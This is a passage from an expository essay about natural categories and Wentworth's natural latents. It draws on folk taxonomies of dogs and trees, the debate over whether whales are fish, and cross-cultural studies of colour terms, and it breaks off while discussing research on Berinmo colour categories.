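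Mediation also holds approximately. Once someone knows the general properties of dogs, examining one random set of dogs hardly helps to predict another. The main exceptions are relatives, since puppies from one litter resemble each other more than two average dogs do. But if there are 500 million dogs and each has 20 living close relatives, then of the million pairs that take one dog from each of two random sets of 1,000, on average only 1,000,000 × 20/500,000,000 = 0.04 would be related. Sets from two neighbouring villages would be much worse parts, because many of the dogs in one would have cousins in the other and both would contain the same local breeds.

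Individual dogs can also be the parts under the weaker form of redundancy, in which any single dog is left out. Wentworth prefers this form mathematically, but it gives weaker guarantees.

Nobody meets a random sample of dogs. A child may know a few dozen, many of them related. Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, a review of their research on how people in different societies think about living things, observe that people who have met quite different dogs still form much the same concept of a dog. Redundancy would explain this, since even 30 randomly chosen dogs are enough to estimate a trait's average to within about a fifth of its standard deviation. Medin and Atran instead attribute it to an evolved learning system that leads people with different experiences to similar concepts, which would explain it equally well.

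### What people know about dogs and what they don't

Whether an animal is a dog is a separate latent from the general properties of dogs. The latent's parts are the features of that one animal, such as its face, fur, bark and genome. It easily passes the redundancy test, because most people can recognise a dog from its face or bark alone, and a laboratory can identify one from the DNA in a little saliva.

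A hypothetical yard with equal numbers of dogs and cats illustrates mediation. If an animal hidden behind a fence there barks, it probably has longer legs than a cat, because it is probably a dog. For someone who already knew it was a dog, the bark would add much less information about leg length, though still some, since a deep bark suggests a large dog and large dogs have long legs. A fuller account would therefore need size as another latent.

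Hunn (1975) wrote in *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom* that no simple rule separates dogs from cats, although people easily recognize examples of each. We should expect this if both categories are clusters.

The general properties of dogs include far more than anyone knows. Wentworth estimates that the consensus genome alone, meaning the typical sequence of a dog's DNA, takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, and nobody can discover it by looking at dogs. Limited memory favours small summaries, but this one is much too big to remember, so limited memory can't be why people have the concept of a dog. People seem to treat dogs as if they were independent given some general properties, while knowing only a few of those properties. Wentworth says that why this is useful is an open question, but he offers a partial answer based on word learning. Speakers who have met different dogs need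 something in common to refer to, and a latent can serve even if none of them knows its full value.

Psychologists had already described something very similar, an assumption they call an "essence placeholder". Medin and Atran report evidence from several cultures that people assume each species has a hidden nature that causes its typical looks and behaviour, often without any idea of what that nature is. In *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, Atran (1998) gives the example of an albino tiger cub that purrs and has three legs. People still think it is by nature a striped, four-legged animal that roars, whereas they don't think a beanbag chair is missing its legs, although most chairs have four.

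An essence placeholder works much like a latent whose value is mostly unknown. One possible answer to Wentworth's question is that the placeholder helps people judge how far to generalise. Someone who sees chocolate make one dog ill can reasonably keep it away from all dogs without understanding canine digestion. Biologists reject the idea that every member of a species shares a hidden essence, but the latent consists of statistics about a population, so it doesn't require one.

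### Berlin's ranks

If species are natural categories, people in different societies should recognise many of the same ones. Anthropologists have tested this by recording folk taxonomies, the ranked classifications of plants and animals in a community's everyday language. Brent Berlin set out the standard scheme, which has five ranks:

| Rank | Animal example | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | animal | plant |
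| Life-form | mammal | tree |
| Generic species | dog | oak |
| Folk-specific | poodle | white oak |
| Folk-varietal | toy poodle | swamp white oak |

A rank is more than a level in a hierarchy. Furniture includes chairs and vehicles include cars, but people don't treat "chair" and "car" as being at the same level in any way that helps them reason about either. In contrast, Atran argues that people everywhere treat termites, pigs and lemon trees as kinds of the same rank, even though these have almost nothing else in common. He calls kinds at this rank "generic species" because most of the large animals and trees in any one place are the only local species of their genus, so people who live there don't need to distinguish a genus from a species.

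The rank of generic species contains most of the categories in every folk taxonomy. It also has a biological basis, because members of a generic species can usually breed with each other but not with members of another. Breeding mixes genes within the group, and the barrier to breeding with other groups keeps their genes out, so thousands of traits stay together, much as rigidity keeps the parts of a chair together.

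People can have these categories without having words for all of them. Berlin, Breedlove and Raven found that speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, had no word for plants in general but still treated plants and animals as separate classes. In 1966 they had concluded that folk and scientific classifications need not correspond, because folk classifications serve particular practical needs. Ralph Bulmer disagreed, based on his work in New Guinea, and Hunn reports that by 1974 Berlin also thought the two systems were fundamentally alike.

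### How closely folk names match species

Hunn spent nine months recording the animal names of Tzeltal speakers in Tenejapa, a community of at least 10,000 people. His informants named an animal in Tzeltal, and he or a specialist identified it scientifically. He counted 563 categories, 342 of them at the generic rank. To compare the categories with scientific ones, he used an index that runs from 0, when every folk category matches a scientific group, to 1, when the mismatch is as large as possible. Mammals scored 0.07, and birds seemed likely to score lower.

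Hunn counts a folk category as a perfect match if it coincides with a scientific group of any rank, such as a genus or a family, so the 93% figure for Tzeltal names is not the share that pick out a single species. He also relied mainly on six informants, with supporting evidence from no more than 70 others, and combined their knowledge into that of an imaginary "omniscient informant". This composite distinguishes five kinds of robin, although no real informant knew all five. Combining the most observant people's distinctions probably makes the match look closer than it would for a typical villager.

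Other studies have counted names and found looser matches. *Wild plant folk nomenclature of the Mongol herdsmen*, a study in a nature reserve in Inner Mongolia, reports that 78 plant names, or 53% of the total, each correspond to one scientific species, subspecies or variety. Among the rest, some species have two or three names. These synonyms hardly count against the hypothesis, since people with two words for horsetail can still have one concept of it. *Ethnotaxonomy of birds by the inhabitants of Pedra Branca Village* reports that people in this Brazilian village gave 139 names for 117 species of wild birds.

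The weakest agreement comes from southwestern Angola. *Preserving Ethnoveterinary Medicine (EVM) along the Transhumance Routes in Southwestern Angola* lists 149 folk names for 89 kinds of plant, and 54% of the names matched the same species in an earlier list. But a comparison with other datasets found 18 shared species and only nine names that consistently referred to them. Some names covered two or more species. These percentages all measure agreement between words, and none is directly comparable with Hunn's index. They do show that a list of local names is a poor substitute for asking people which plants they group together.

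Hunn described the Tzeltal and scientists as having reached similar classifications "quite independently". The Tzeltal did work independently of European naturalists, but Atran points out that scientific classification grew out of folk categories, so the historical match is partly between two human traditions. Later evidence from breeding and genetics depends less on folk categories, and it supports many of the same divisions, at least for large animals and flowering plants. The match is worse for small creatures, and a single Tzeltal category, *pehpen*, covers all butterflies and moths.

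One case from the sixteenth century can't prove much, but it is harder to attribute to researchers' methods because no biologist was prompting the people involved. When Spaniards brought horses to the lands of the Itza' Maya, in what is now Guatemala, the Itza' classified the horse as a kind of tapir. Medin and Atran note that the tapir was the only local member of the horse's order of hoofed mammals. The two animals have little in common in everyday life, since horses are tame and not eaten, while tapirs are wild, spend much of their time in water and are good to eat.

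### Inferences from one kind to another

Atran and his colleagues tested how much people expect the members of a category to share, since names show only where people draw the lines. They asked 12 Itza' and 21 people raised in Michigan questions such as whether all other birds would be susceptible to a disease if all black vultures were. The diseases had invented names, so nobody could know the answers. The questions ranged from generalising from a variety to a folk-specific kind, through generalising from a folk-specific kind to a generic species, and so on up to all animals or all plants.

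Both groups were about as willing to generalise from a folk-specific kind to a generic species as from a variety to a folk-specific kind. On questions such as whether squirrels would share a property of red squirrels, the Itza' answered that "all" would 49% of the time. Both groups were much less willing to generalise to categories above the generic species. Medin and Atran report that botanical experts in the United States also favoured the generic rank.

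The Michigan result is surprising because many Americans struggle to identify generic species. In a separate study, American students on a nature walk called 75% of the species they saw just "tree". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch had found that American students most readily recognise and name things at the level of tree or fish. If people generalised only from visible similarity, Americans should have generalised most confidently at that level, but they expected beeches to share hidden properties with other beeches.

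Atran, Estin and colleagues concluded that people expect plants and animals to divide into kinds with distinct underlying causes, and that this expectation is partly independent of experience. Atran also suggests that it is innate, and some evidence from brain injuries fits this. In *Folkbiology in Endangered Languages*, Stringer describes a patient, J.B.R., who after a brain infection could describe torches and compasses but could not name camels or buttercups.

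As with word learning, if the expectation is innate, human agreement would be weaker evidence about other kinds of mind, though evolution probably wouldn't have favoured the expectation unless inferences within a species usually worked. The experiment also doesn't rule out learning. Americans know a lot about dogs and cats, and may have generalised from them to beeches and elms. Atran argues that language and stories alone couldn't create such an expectation, but his data don't settle the question.

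### Expertise and local use

Atran, Medin and Ross write in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* that all societies seem to classify plants and animals in similar ways. But experience strongly affects which categories people have. Medin and Atran describe a survey in which students at Northwestern University, near Chicago, saw 80 tree names and circled the ones they had heard of. Over 90% recognised maple and pine, but fewer than half recognised alder, hawthorn or hackberry, which all grow near the campus. In quotations from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, use of the word "tree" fell by 26% between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while use of names like "oak" and "maple" fell by 50%. People may therefore lack a latent that is available in their environment if they rarely look at it.

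Expertise can also change how people use a category. When American students hear that one disease affects coyotes and wolves and another affects coyotes and cows, they think the second is more likely to affect all mammals, because coyotes and cows are less alike. The Itza' don't reason this way, and neither did park workers in the United States when asked about diseases of trees, which they know well. Both groups knew the species well, so knowledge, rather than language or schooling, probably explains much of the difference. For example, when the Itza' hear that goats and mice share a property, they may look for an ecological cause, such as bats that bite both.

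Local interests matter more when people group species together or divide them up. Atran asked 12 Itza' and 12 Michigan students to sort their local mammals. Both groups put the opossum with skunks and porcupines, although it is a marsupial and only distantly related to either. The Itza' also grouped monkeys, squirrels and raccoons together because these animals live in trees. They judged foxes closer to cats than to dogs because of size and hunting habits, though they knew that foxes have dog-like snouts and paws.

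Below the rank of generic species, such as dog or oak, the Itza' distinguish red mahogany from white mahogany, even though the red kind looks no redder. Atran thinks it is called red because it looks finer and because red is associated with the east wind, which brings rain. These cases suggest that agreement is strongest at the rank of generic species.

The wording of the question also affects the results. When Medin and Atran's team first asked the Itza' to sort animals by similarity, people disagreed and often gave practical reasons, such as that tapirs don't carry loads. The team then asked which animals "go together by nature", and the answers looked like taxonomies from elsewhere. The change made no significant difference to American students' answers. This is a real weakness of the sorting evidence, because the researchers kept the question that produced the familiar pattern. They can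 reply that people have several classifications for different purposes and that the new question picked out the general one. The story of the horse and the tapir supports this reply.

### No single atom is a dog

A commenter on Wentworth's post raised a more technical objection to treating being a dog as redundant information, because the state of a single atom in a dog is equally possible in a cat or an elephant. The information lies in how the atoms combine, which information theorists call synergy. The simplest example is whether two fair coin flips match. The two flips together reveal this one bit of information, but either flip alone reveals nothing about it.

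A fragment of a dog's DNA may be enough to identify the species. For a case where a fragment would not be enough, the commenter imagined a tiny machine in which every atom has a precise job. The position of one arm might be consistent with either gathering material or travelling, so no small piece would reveal what the whole machine was doing.

Wentworth agreed that this was a problem and called it an active topic of research. He would like a condition weaker than requiring the dog to be recognisable from any single atom, but much stronger than requiring it to be recognisable with any one atom missing. One candidate is that the dog be recognisable from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. A dog has so many atoms that such a sample would still show its shape. However, one can construct artificial systems in which any 2% of the pieces reveal a message and any smaller sample reveals nothing.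 These constructions need each piece to hold an exponentially large amount of information, so Wentworth suggested that a reasonable limit on the size of the pieces might make the idea work, but he had no proof.

The commenter considered two other solutions. The first treats moments in time as the parts, since each frame of a video shows that the animal is a dog. This works, but it leaves out concepts that depend on how pieces fit together at a single moment. The second builds up in levels, from atoms to molecules and so on, with each level supplying the parts for the next. The commenter admitted that this doesn't quite work.

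The argument about dogs uses faces, barks and genomes as parts, rather than single atoms, so the objection doesn't refute it. But the objection does show that the argument depends on somebody having already picked out those parts.

### Too many latents

Another commenter asked what stops a mind from learning a separate concept for every group of dogs. For example, three-legged grey dogs share the general properties of dogs, plus having three legs and being grey, so they have their own latent. Even 100 dogs can form about 10^30 groups. No mind could store a concept for each, and the definition of a natural latent includes no rule for choosing which to keep.

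A plausible rule is to keep a category only if membership predicts things that weren't used to choose its members. If we hear a bark and conclude that an animal is a dog, we can predict things about its teeth, its diseases and the length of its pregnancies. If we learn that a dog is grey and has three legs, we can predict that it probably limps, but little beyond what "dog", "grey" and "three-legged" each predict separately. The rule keeps "dog" and probably "poodle" and excludes most of the 10^30 groups. But nobody has derived it from the two conditions, and because categories differ in how much they predict, someone would still have to choose how much extra prediction is enough.

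People classify animals selectively. Hunn found that the Tzeltal don't subdivide 84% of their generic animal categories. Usefulness explains some of their choices, and Hunn thought it helped explain why they distinguish 42 kinds of ants, bees and wasps but only eight of butterflies and moths. But they don't subdivide turkeys or ducks, which they keep, while they have several subdivisions for spiders and flies, which matter little to them. They also name 158 categories of birds, most of which have no known cultural importance. People seem to notice many differences just because they are there, as the hypothesis predicts.

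### Breeds, hybrids and ancestors

Dogs are an unusually awkward species because two poodles share many traits that they don't share with a greyhound, so individual dogs aren't independent given the general properties of dogs. Large random sets of dogs avoid the problem because each contains roughly the same mix of breeds. Another solution is to layer the latents, with one for each breed and another for what the breeds have in common. In either case, the mix of breeds depends partly on people. The Tzeltal recognise three kinds of dog, the "true dog", the "Ladino dog" and the "police dog", and Hunn describes the last two as obviously recent. If breeders changed enough dogs, the general properties of dogs would change.

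Dogs can produce fertile young with wolves and coyotes, and these hybrids blur the edge of the category. A few hybrids would barely change the average traits of dogs. If 1% of the animals in a sample of dogs were half wolf and halfway between dogs and wolves in every trait, they would shift the sample's averages by only 0.5% of the difference between the two. But if hybrids became common enough to fill the gap, the two clusters would merge, and "dog" would no longer be a separate natural category.

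The gap has also not always existed. Atran, following the biologist Ernst Mayr, notes that species look sharply separate to someone who observes them in one place over a few generations, but shade into one another across long distances and geological time. Dogs descend from wolves through an unbroken series of parents and offspring, and no generation in that series was the first to be dogs. "Dog" is therefore a natural category among animals alive at about the same time, but much less so among all the animals that have ever lived.

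## Trees and fish: categories without a common ancestor of their own

Shared descent explains most of what dogs have in common. It can't explain what trees have in common in the same way, because any ancestor that all trees share is also an ancestor of nettles, strawberries and dandelions. Biologists who classify by descent therefore have no group called "trees". Yet people who write about natural concepts often use "tree" as an example, and almost everyone recognises one easily. Either trees aren't a natural category, or a natural category doesn't have to consist of an ancestor and all its descendants.

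### Wood comes and goes

In *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)*, the blogger eukaryote (2021) writes that either the common ancestor of the maple and the mulberry was not a tree, and the two became trees separately, or the common ancestor of the stinging nettle and the strawberry was a tree, and those two separately stopped being trees. The same puzzle arises for most pairs of plants.

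Plants have both lost and gained wood many times. Botanists think the common ancestor of all flowering plants was woody, which would mean that today's soft-stemmed flowers descend from plants that had wood. Among plants native to the Canary Islands, wood evolved at least 38 times. Wood is the part of a tree that is hardest to imagine a soft-stemmed plant evolving, though it doesn't make a plant a tree by itself, since shrubs have it too.

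The way plants grow makes it easier than it sounds for a lineage to gain or lose wood. Every tree begins as a soft sprout that lengthens from its tip (primary growth). Later it also thickens, laying down wood and bark (secondary growth). A lineage can lose its wood by never starting secondary growth. It can also gain wood without evolving much that is new. In 2008, Siegbert Melzer and colleagues disabled two genes that control flowering in *Arabidopsis*, a small soft-stemmed weed used in genetics labs, and grew the plants in summer-like light. The plants developed woody stems, which the species otherwise never has. eukaryote quotes the plant geneticist Andrew Groover, who thought it would be "folly" to look for genes that poplars have and *Arabidopsis* lacks. Trees and herbs probably use much the same genes in different amounts.

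One reader of the essay suggested that all flowering plants may carry the machinery for making wood, switched off in some lineages, and that the island plants switched it back on rather than evolving it again. If so, the 38 cases are weaker evidence that environments repeatedly favour the same design, because the plants all started with the same parts. Fossils provide better evidence. Other readers pointed out that some extinct relatives of horsetails and club mosses also grew into trees, and that their lineages split from the ancestors of flowering plants long before flowers existed.

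### What the category predicts

eukaryote defines a tree as a big, long-lived, self-supporting plant with leaves and wood. These features go together for a reason. Plants compete for light, and a plant that overtops its neighbours shades them. Height needs a stiff support, wood provides one, and a tall trunk takes years to build, so only a long-lived plant can profit from it. Readers of the essay, who didn't claim to be botanists, suggested further advantages, such as keeping leaves away from ground fires and grazing animals and exposing them to more moving air.

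Someone who knows only that a plant is a tree can predict that it casts shade, that grass may struggle beneath it, that it will probably still be there next year, and that its trunk will burn and might make a plank. The inference also works in reverse. A stump shows that something tall stood there, and a large patch of shade in a field suggests a trunk. "Tree" does fairly well by the rule that a category is worth having when membership predicts things that weren't used to choose the members.

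The category "tree" is much less useful for predicting other traits. Knowing that a plant is a tree isn't enough to determine whether it has needles or broad leaves, whether its fruit is edible, or what most of its DNA looks like, because these depend on the kind of tree. Europeans named the Seattle neighbourhood of Magnolia after trees that were really madronas, which are only distantly related to magnolias. Anyone who relied on the name would have expected the wrong flowers, but would still have been right to expect shade.

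The features can also come apart. A banana plant may reach 40 feet, but it has no wood and its stalk dies back after fruiting. Palms are tall and long-lived, yet they lack the kind of secondary growth that produces wood in the botanical sense. Whitebark pine can grow as an upright tree or, in harsh conditions near the treeline, as a low shrub, so a single species lies on both sides of the boundary. These cases blur the edge of the category without dissolving its centre. In a discussion under eukaryote's essay, the writer Zack Davis pointed out that a clustering procedure can give a plant partial membership, such as 0.66 in "tree" and 0.34 in "shrub". (He made up the numbers to illustrate the idea.)

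Trees pass some of the tests for a cluster and fail one. Sorting plants by shape or by use gives a group that is recognisably trees, but sorting them by ancestry scatters that group across the plant kingdom. The ancestry objection therefore shows that "tree" isn't robust to every broad choice of properties, which "dog" very nearly is. It doesn't show that the category is useless or invented, and eukaryote explicitly rejects that conclusion about wood.

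### A latent over latents

The objection also leads to a technical problem. Firs share far more with one another than they do with acacias, so no single latent can account for what every pair of trees has in common. A reader who commented on Wentworth's 2024 forum post on natural latents described this problem and proposed a fix.

An artificial example makes the problem exact. Suppose that coin flips decide the traits of trees. Ten flips settle traits that all trees share. Another 20 flips for each kind of tree settle the traits of that kind, and another 50 for each individual settle the rest. Two firs then share 30 bits of information, while a fir and an acacia share only 10. Now take individual trees as the parts and look for a latent:

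- If the latent is the 10 general bits, any tree reveals it, so redundancy holds. But two firs still share the 20 bits about firs, so mediation fails.
- If the latent is the 30 bits that firs share, it explains the resemblance between two firs. But an acacia reveals only 10 of those bits, so redundancy fails.

No other latent works either. A latent that one can determine from either a fir or an acacia alone can contain at most the 10 bits the two trees share, and conditioning on those 10 bits never makes two firs independent.

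The repair changes the parts, in three steps:

1. Sort the trees into kinds, such as fir, acacia and elm.
2. Find the latent for each kind. In the example, each is a set of 30 bits, and individual trees of that kind are independent once it is known.
3. Treat those latents as the parts, and look for a latent over them. Any two kinds share exactly the 10 general bits, and each kind reveals all 10, so both conditions hold.

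"Tree" is then a summary of kinds of tree, and it describes individual trees only through their kinds. The commenter adds that the hierarchy could have any number of levels, with subtypes below the kinds, and plants and living things above trees.

The idea also explains a plausible mistake. Someone who lives where all the trees are firs will include needles and cones in their concept of a tree, and won't recognise an acacia as one. Their concept contains everything trees have in common, but they can't tell which of its features all trees share. Seeing an acacia would fix this, while seeing a spruce would help much less because spruces also have needles and cones.

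A defender of "tree" as a natural category would first have to show that real kinds of tree are independent of one another given "tree". Firs, spruces and pines aren't, since they are all conifers. The obvious answer is to add a level for conifers, but if each new level joins the kinds that share the most, the hierarchy will tend to follow ancestry, which doesn't separate trees from other plants. Acacias are legumes, so their closest relatives include peas and beans. A procedure that kept merging the most similar kinds across all their traits would probably put acacias with peas long before it put them with firs, and no level of the resulting hierarchy would correspond to "tree".

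The commenter allows that one thing can belong to two hierarchies at once, which might help. A particular gear is both an instance of the general kind "gear" and a component of some machine, and neither classification ranks above the other. Similarly, an acacia could belong to one hierarchy based on descent and another based on how plants grow. This seems the right way to defend "tree" as a natural category, but it requires first choosing to look at height, wood and lifespan, and the theory has no rule for that choice beyond robustness.

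Sorting trees into kinds also needs a rule. Another comment suggests fixing a tolerance, grouping the trees so that any two in the same group share less information than the tolerance once the group's latent is known, and then repeating the process on the groups. The comment tentatively suggests always making the tolerance as small as possible. This can't be right as stated, because a group with only one tree has no pairs and passes automatically. The rule needs some penalty for having too many groups, and the size of that penalty would determine the boundaries between kinds.

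Translation between minds is a further problem, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that two agents can agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. For a gas, the parts are regions of space that both agents can point to, but for "tree" they are concepts inside each agent's own model. To apply the theorem to "tree", someone must first establish that both agents have equivalent latents for fir, acacia and elm, and that they are summarising a similar list of kinds. An agent whose list includes bananas and bamboo would get a slightly different summary.

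It is easier to get a latent by using large random batches of trees as the parts, as in the example of dogs, but this works for almost any collection. Two large random batches from a heap of firs and spoons would have nearly the same share of spoons and average object length, even though firs and spoons don't form a useful category. Using kinds as the parts is a better test, because "fir" and "spoon" share almost nothing for a higher latent to summarise. Botanists could in principle run this test by measuring many traits in many kinds of tree, then checking whether the traits of one kind still help predict those of distantly related kinds after accounting for "tree". The comment contains no such calculation, so the repair is promising but incomplete.

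### Words for trees, plants and animals

The anthropologist Cecil Brown did the best-known work on whether "tree" is only a European category. He compared words for plant life-forms, the broad rank above oak and fir, in many unrelated languages and concluded that languages tend to add these words in a fairly regular order. "Tree" comes first, usually followed by a word for small soft-stemmed plants or for grasses, and words for vines and bushes tend to come later. This suggests that the category is not just European, since we would otherwise expect languages elsewhere to lack a word for trees or to group them with quite different things.

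The order fits the idea that trees are an unusually prominent cluster, but Brown inferred it largely from which words occur together in languages today, not from direct evidence of how languages changed. Languages with a word for "vine" nearly always have one for "tree", but many languages with a word for "tree" have none for "vine". "Tree" may also come first for a practical reason. Many languages use the same word for trees and wood, as Danish does with *træ*, so people may have needed a word for the material first and then extended it to the plants that supply it. Both explanations could be true, since having wood is one of the main things we can predict about a plant from knowing it's a tree.

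Words at the next level up are much less stable. *The Evolution of Inclusive Folk‑Biological Labels and the Cultural Maintenance of Meaning* (Hong, 2023) examined how individuals in 23 ethnic and linguistic groups in southwest China understood words such as "plant" and "animal". People differed significantly over what these words covered, although linguists often assume that speakers of the same language agree on what its words mean.

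Hong bases his explanation on how people learn words. A child who sees someone point at a dog and say "kumi" (an invented word) could take it to mean dog, mammal or animal. Categories at the level of dog or oak come to mind most easily, and people seldom correct each other's guesses in everyday talk. In Hong's fieldwork, villagers remarked that bears are dangerous or that certain spiders are inedible, but nobody seemed to discuss what bears and spiders have in common. Half the speakers in a community could therefore think "kumi" means dog, while 30% think it means mammal and 20% animal, and a visiting anthropologist might easily record only the most common meaning.

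Institutions can keep a word's meaning broad by using it in situations where narrower meanings don't fit. A biology teacher, for example, tells a class that cats, cows and sparrows are all animals. Scripture can do the same. In Genesis, God creates living creatures of every kind, and the Quran uses similarly broad words that other languages have borrowed. Hong supports this account by comparing cases among the Lisu people of Yunnan where such institutions were present with cases where they were absent, and by citing Chinese historical texts in which the meanings of inclusive terms shifted over time.

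All 23 groups live in one region of one country, so the amount of variation may differ elsewhere. The study is also about words, so the speakers may still share the concept of an animal. Hong cites an experiment in which infants as young as eight months distinguished animals from other objects and expected animals to have filled insides.

Still, trees are a problem for anyone who equates natural categories with branches of descent. Animals form a single branch, and land plants more or less do too, but trees don't. Yet Brown's order and Hong's results suggest that "tree" is a more stable word than "animal" or "plant", although the two researchers didn't measure the same thing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if shared ancestry made a category easy to name. The stability of a word seems to depend on whether the members of the category look alike and whether people have a reason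 to talk about them together. Bears and spiders, for example, share an ancestor and much of their cell biology, but few visible features.

### Are whales fish?

Unlike trees, which are scattered across many branches of descent, fish make up most of a single branch. The everyday category leaves out the four-limbed animals, which descend from early fish, even though tuna are more closely related to people than to sharks. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this to tease people who insist that whales are not fish. In a 2021 Twitter thread that Davis quotes in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, he argued that a genealogical definition of "fish" would include all mammals, whales among them, and that a definition that ignores genealogy might as well include whales too, because they swim and have fins.

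The last step doesn't follow, because ordinary fish share far more than their shape. Nearly all of them have gills, most are cold-blooded, and 97% of known species lay eggs. Whales breathe air, are warm-blooded and bear live young. So "fish" without whales is a good cluster even though it isn't a complete branch of the evolutionary tree. "Finned animals that swim in the sea" is also a cluster, though its members share fewer traits. Soares later defended it as the concept a child needs to point at something in the water and say "look, a fish".

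In his 2014 essay "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that category boundaries are like national borders, which can be convenient or inconvenient but not true or false. He imagined King Solomon dividing responsibility for animals between a ministry for *dag*, a Hebrew word that here covers everything with fins in the sea, and a ministry for *behemah*, or land beasts. Solomon assigns whales to the first ministry because it has the boats and the sailors. In Alexander's view, a modern biologist who told Solomon that this was a factual error would be wrong, because Solomon knows what whales are like and has drawn the boundary to suit his aims.

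Davis accepts that Solomon's word wasn't a mistake, but gives a different reason. The sailors' category works because whales and fish share a shape that life in water favours. Someone told that a dolphin is a water-dweller can correctly predict that it has fins and a streamlined body, but would be wrong to predict that it lays eggs. In Davis's view, people's aims determine which properties they look at, but which things cluster on those properties is a fact about the world. He applied this to trees in a comment on eukaryote's essay, which had concluded that categories are "weird and a little arbitrary". Davis replied that resemblance through descent and resemblance through convergent evolution are both real, and show up on different properties.

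He illustrates the idea with two groups of things measured on four properties, one centred on (1, 2, 2, 1) and the other on (8, 9, 9, 10). An object at (1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2) matches the first group on the first two properties and the second group on the last two, much as a dolphin matches fish in shape and mammals in physiology. The example can also support Alexander's view. If all four properties count equally, the object is 11.6 units from the first centre and 9.8 from the second, so it belongs with the second group. If differences in the first two properties count 20% more, the distances become 11.6 and 11.7, and the same object belongs with the first group.

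A commenter called gjm also argued to Davis that someone has to choose the data, the distance measure and the clustering method, because nature doesn't determine these choices. A botanist reasonably counts a corn kernel as a fruit and rhubarb as not one, while a cook reasonably does the opposite. Davis replied that he agreed a distance measure was needed and had said so before. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Alexander is right that more than one boundary can be legitimate and that aims help to choose among them, but as Davis says, aims can't make a boundary informative when the properties it is supposed to predict don't follow it.

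In another of Davis's examples, two thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the other third have high pay and a grand title. Job-seekers can infer the pay exactly from the title, which gives them 0.92 bits of information. If employers then give grand titles to half of the badly paid jobs, the title gives only 0.25 bits. The employers have moved the boundary because workers like grand titles, and job-seekers can predict less from it. Alexander could reply that prediction isn't the only use of words, and gjm gives a harmless case, in which a man named George asks people to call him Fred because he prefers the sound. That is a fair point about how people should speak, but it has little bearing on whether a category is a natural latent, because the two conditions concern only what information the parts carry about one another.

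The philosopher John Dupré takes a more radical view in The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*. He doubts that such a well-established folk category could be shown to be wrong at all. He argues that whales once were fish, that people changed their minds for bad reasons, and that whales are no longer fish because nearly all educated people are now confident they aren't. This is plausible as a claim about the English word "fish", but whales had lungs and produced milk before and after its meaning changed. Anyone who expected a beached whale to have gills would have been as wrong in 1700 as today.

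There is a good reason to give ancestry extra weight, despite the objection, which Davis takes up in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, that it matters only to biologists. Convergent evolution makes unrelated species alike mainly in traits that suit their way of life, such as a streamlined body in water or a tall trunk in a crowded forest. Inheritance also passes on the rest of an organism's traits, including thousands of details that nobody has looked at yet. A biologist who found an unknown enzyme in a dolphin's liver and wanted to know which other animals had it would therefore do better to start with cows than with tuna.

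## Colours and kin terms: one domain, many ways to divide it

Dogs and cats form separate clusters partly because hardly any animals lie between them, but colours have no such gaps, and green shades gradually into blue. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* gives estimates that people can tell apart between a thousand and two million colours, though they usually use only a handful of words for them. Kin terms are similar in that everyone has a mother and a father, and people in every society have brothers, aunts and grandchildren, yet languages group these relatives in hundreds of ways. People everywhere have to classify much the same colours and relatives, so both are a good test of how far a shared world limits the categories people make.

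### A common stock of colour terms

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay published a study of colour words in 20 languages. They counted only "basic" terms. *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* describes a basic term as a single word that comes readily to speakers' minds. The word can't name a kind of some other colour, as "scarlet" names a kind of red, or be restricted to a few things, as "blonde" is to hair and wood.

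Berlin and Kay concluded that languages draw their basic colour terms from a common stock of eleven, which in English are white, black, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, grey, orange, purple and pink. They also proposed that languages add these terms in a rough order. A language with only two terms divides light colours from dark ones, and the third term is for red. Terms for green and yellow come next, followed by one for blue.

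Most of the evidence came from written languages of industrial societies, so trade and schooling might have spread the same categories around the world. To test this, Berlin, Kay and William Merrifield organised the World Color Survey between 1976 and 1980. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes its design. Interviewers showed 330 coloured chips to an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. They showed the chips one at a time, in a fixed random order, and asked for a basic colour term for each. The chips comprised 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten chips ranging from black through grey to white. Speakers also picked the best examples of each term.

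Kay and Terry Regier later used the survey to test whether languages share category centres. For each colour term, they calculated the average position of the chips that speakers gave that name, then measured how far each language's centres were from the nearest centres in other languages. For comparison, they made artificial data by rotating each language's centres around the circle of hues by a random amount. Rotation keeps the spacing of the terms within a language but destroys any agreement between languages. The real centres were closer together across languages than chance would produce.

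This is good evidence against the view that each culture divides colours arbitrarily. But the chips may explain some of the agreement. The survey used the most saturated (vivid) chip available for each hue and lightness, and some hues come in much more vivid chips than others. *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* (Witzel, 2016) raised this problem about a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Its analysis suggested that differences in saturation could explain which chips people named consistently.

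*Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Hadza left many chips unnamed and agreed little on names for most of the others. But when the researchers compared how individuals used their words, they found early forms of the categories common elsewhere. They accept that saturation and naming are related but deny that this changes their conclusions. If Witzel is right, a set of chips with equal saturation should produce less agreement.

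### Boundaries that move

Two languages can have colour categories with similar centres but different edges. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* gives two examples. Zuni, a language of the American Southwest, has no word for orange and includes those colours in its word for yellow. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has five basic colour terms. One covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another extends over yellow, orange and some of green.

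Do these words express different concepts, or are they only different labels for the same ones? In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch reported that the Dani of New Guinea, who have just two colour terms, remembered colours much as English speakers do. This suggested that the underlying concepts were universal. Davidoff, Davies and Roberson (1999), in *Colour categories in a stone-age tribe*, studied the Berinmo and found no support for universal categories. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, then tried to replicate and extend Rosch's work with more experiments on the Berinmo.

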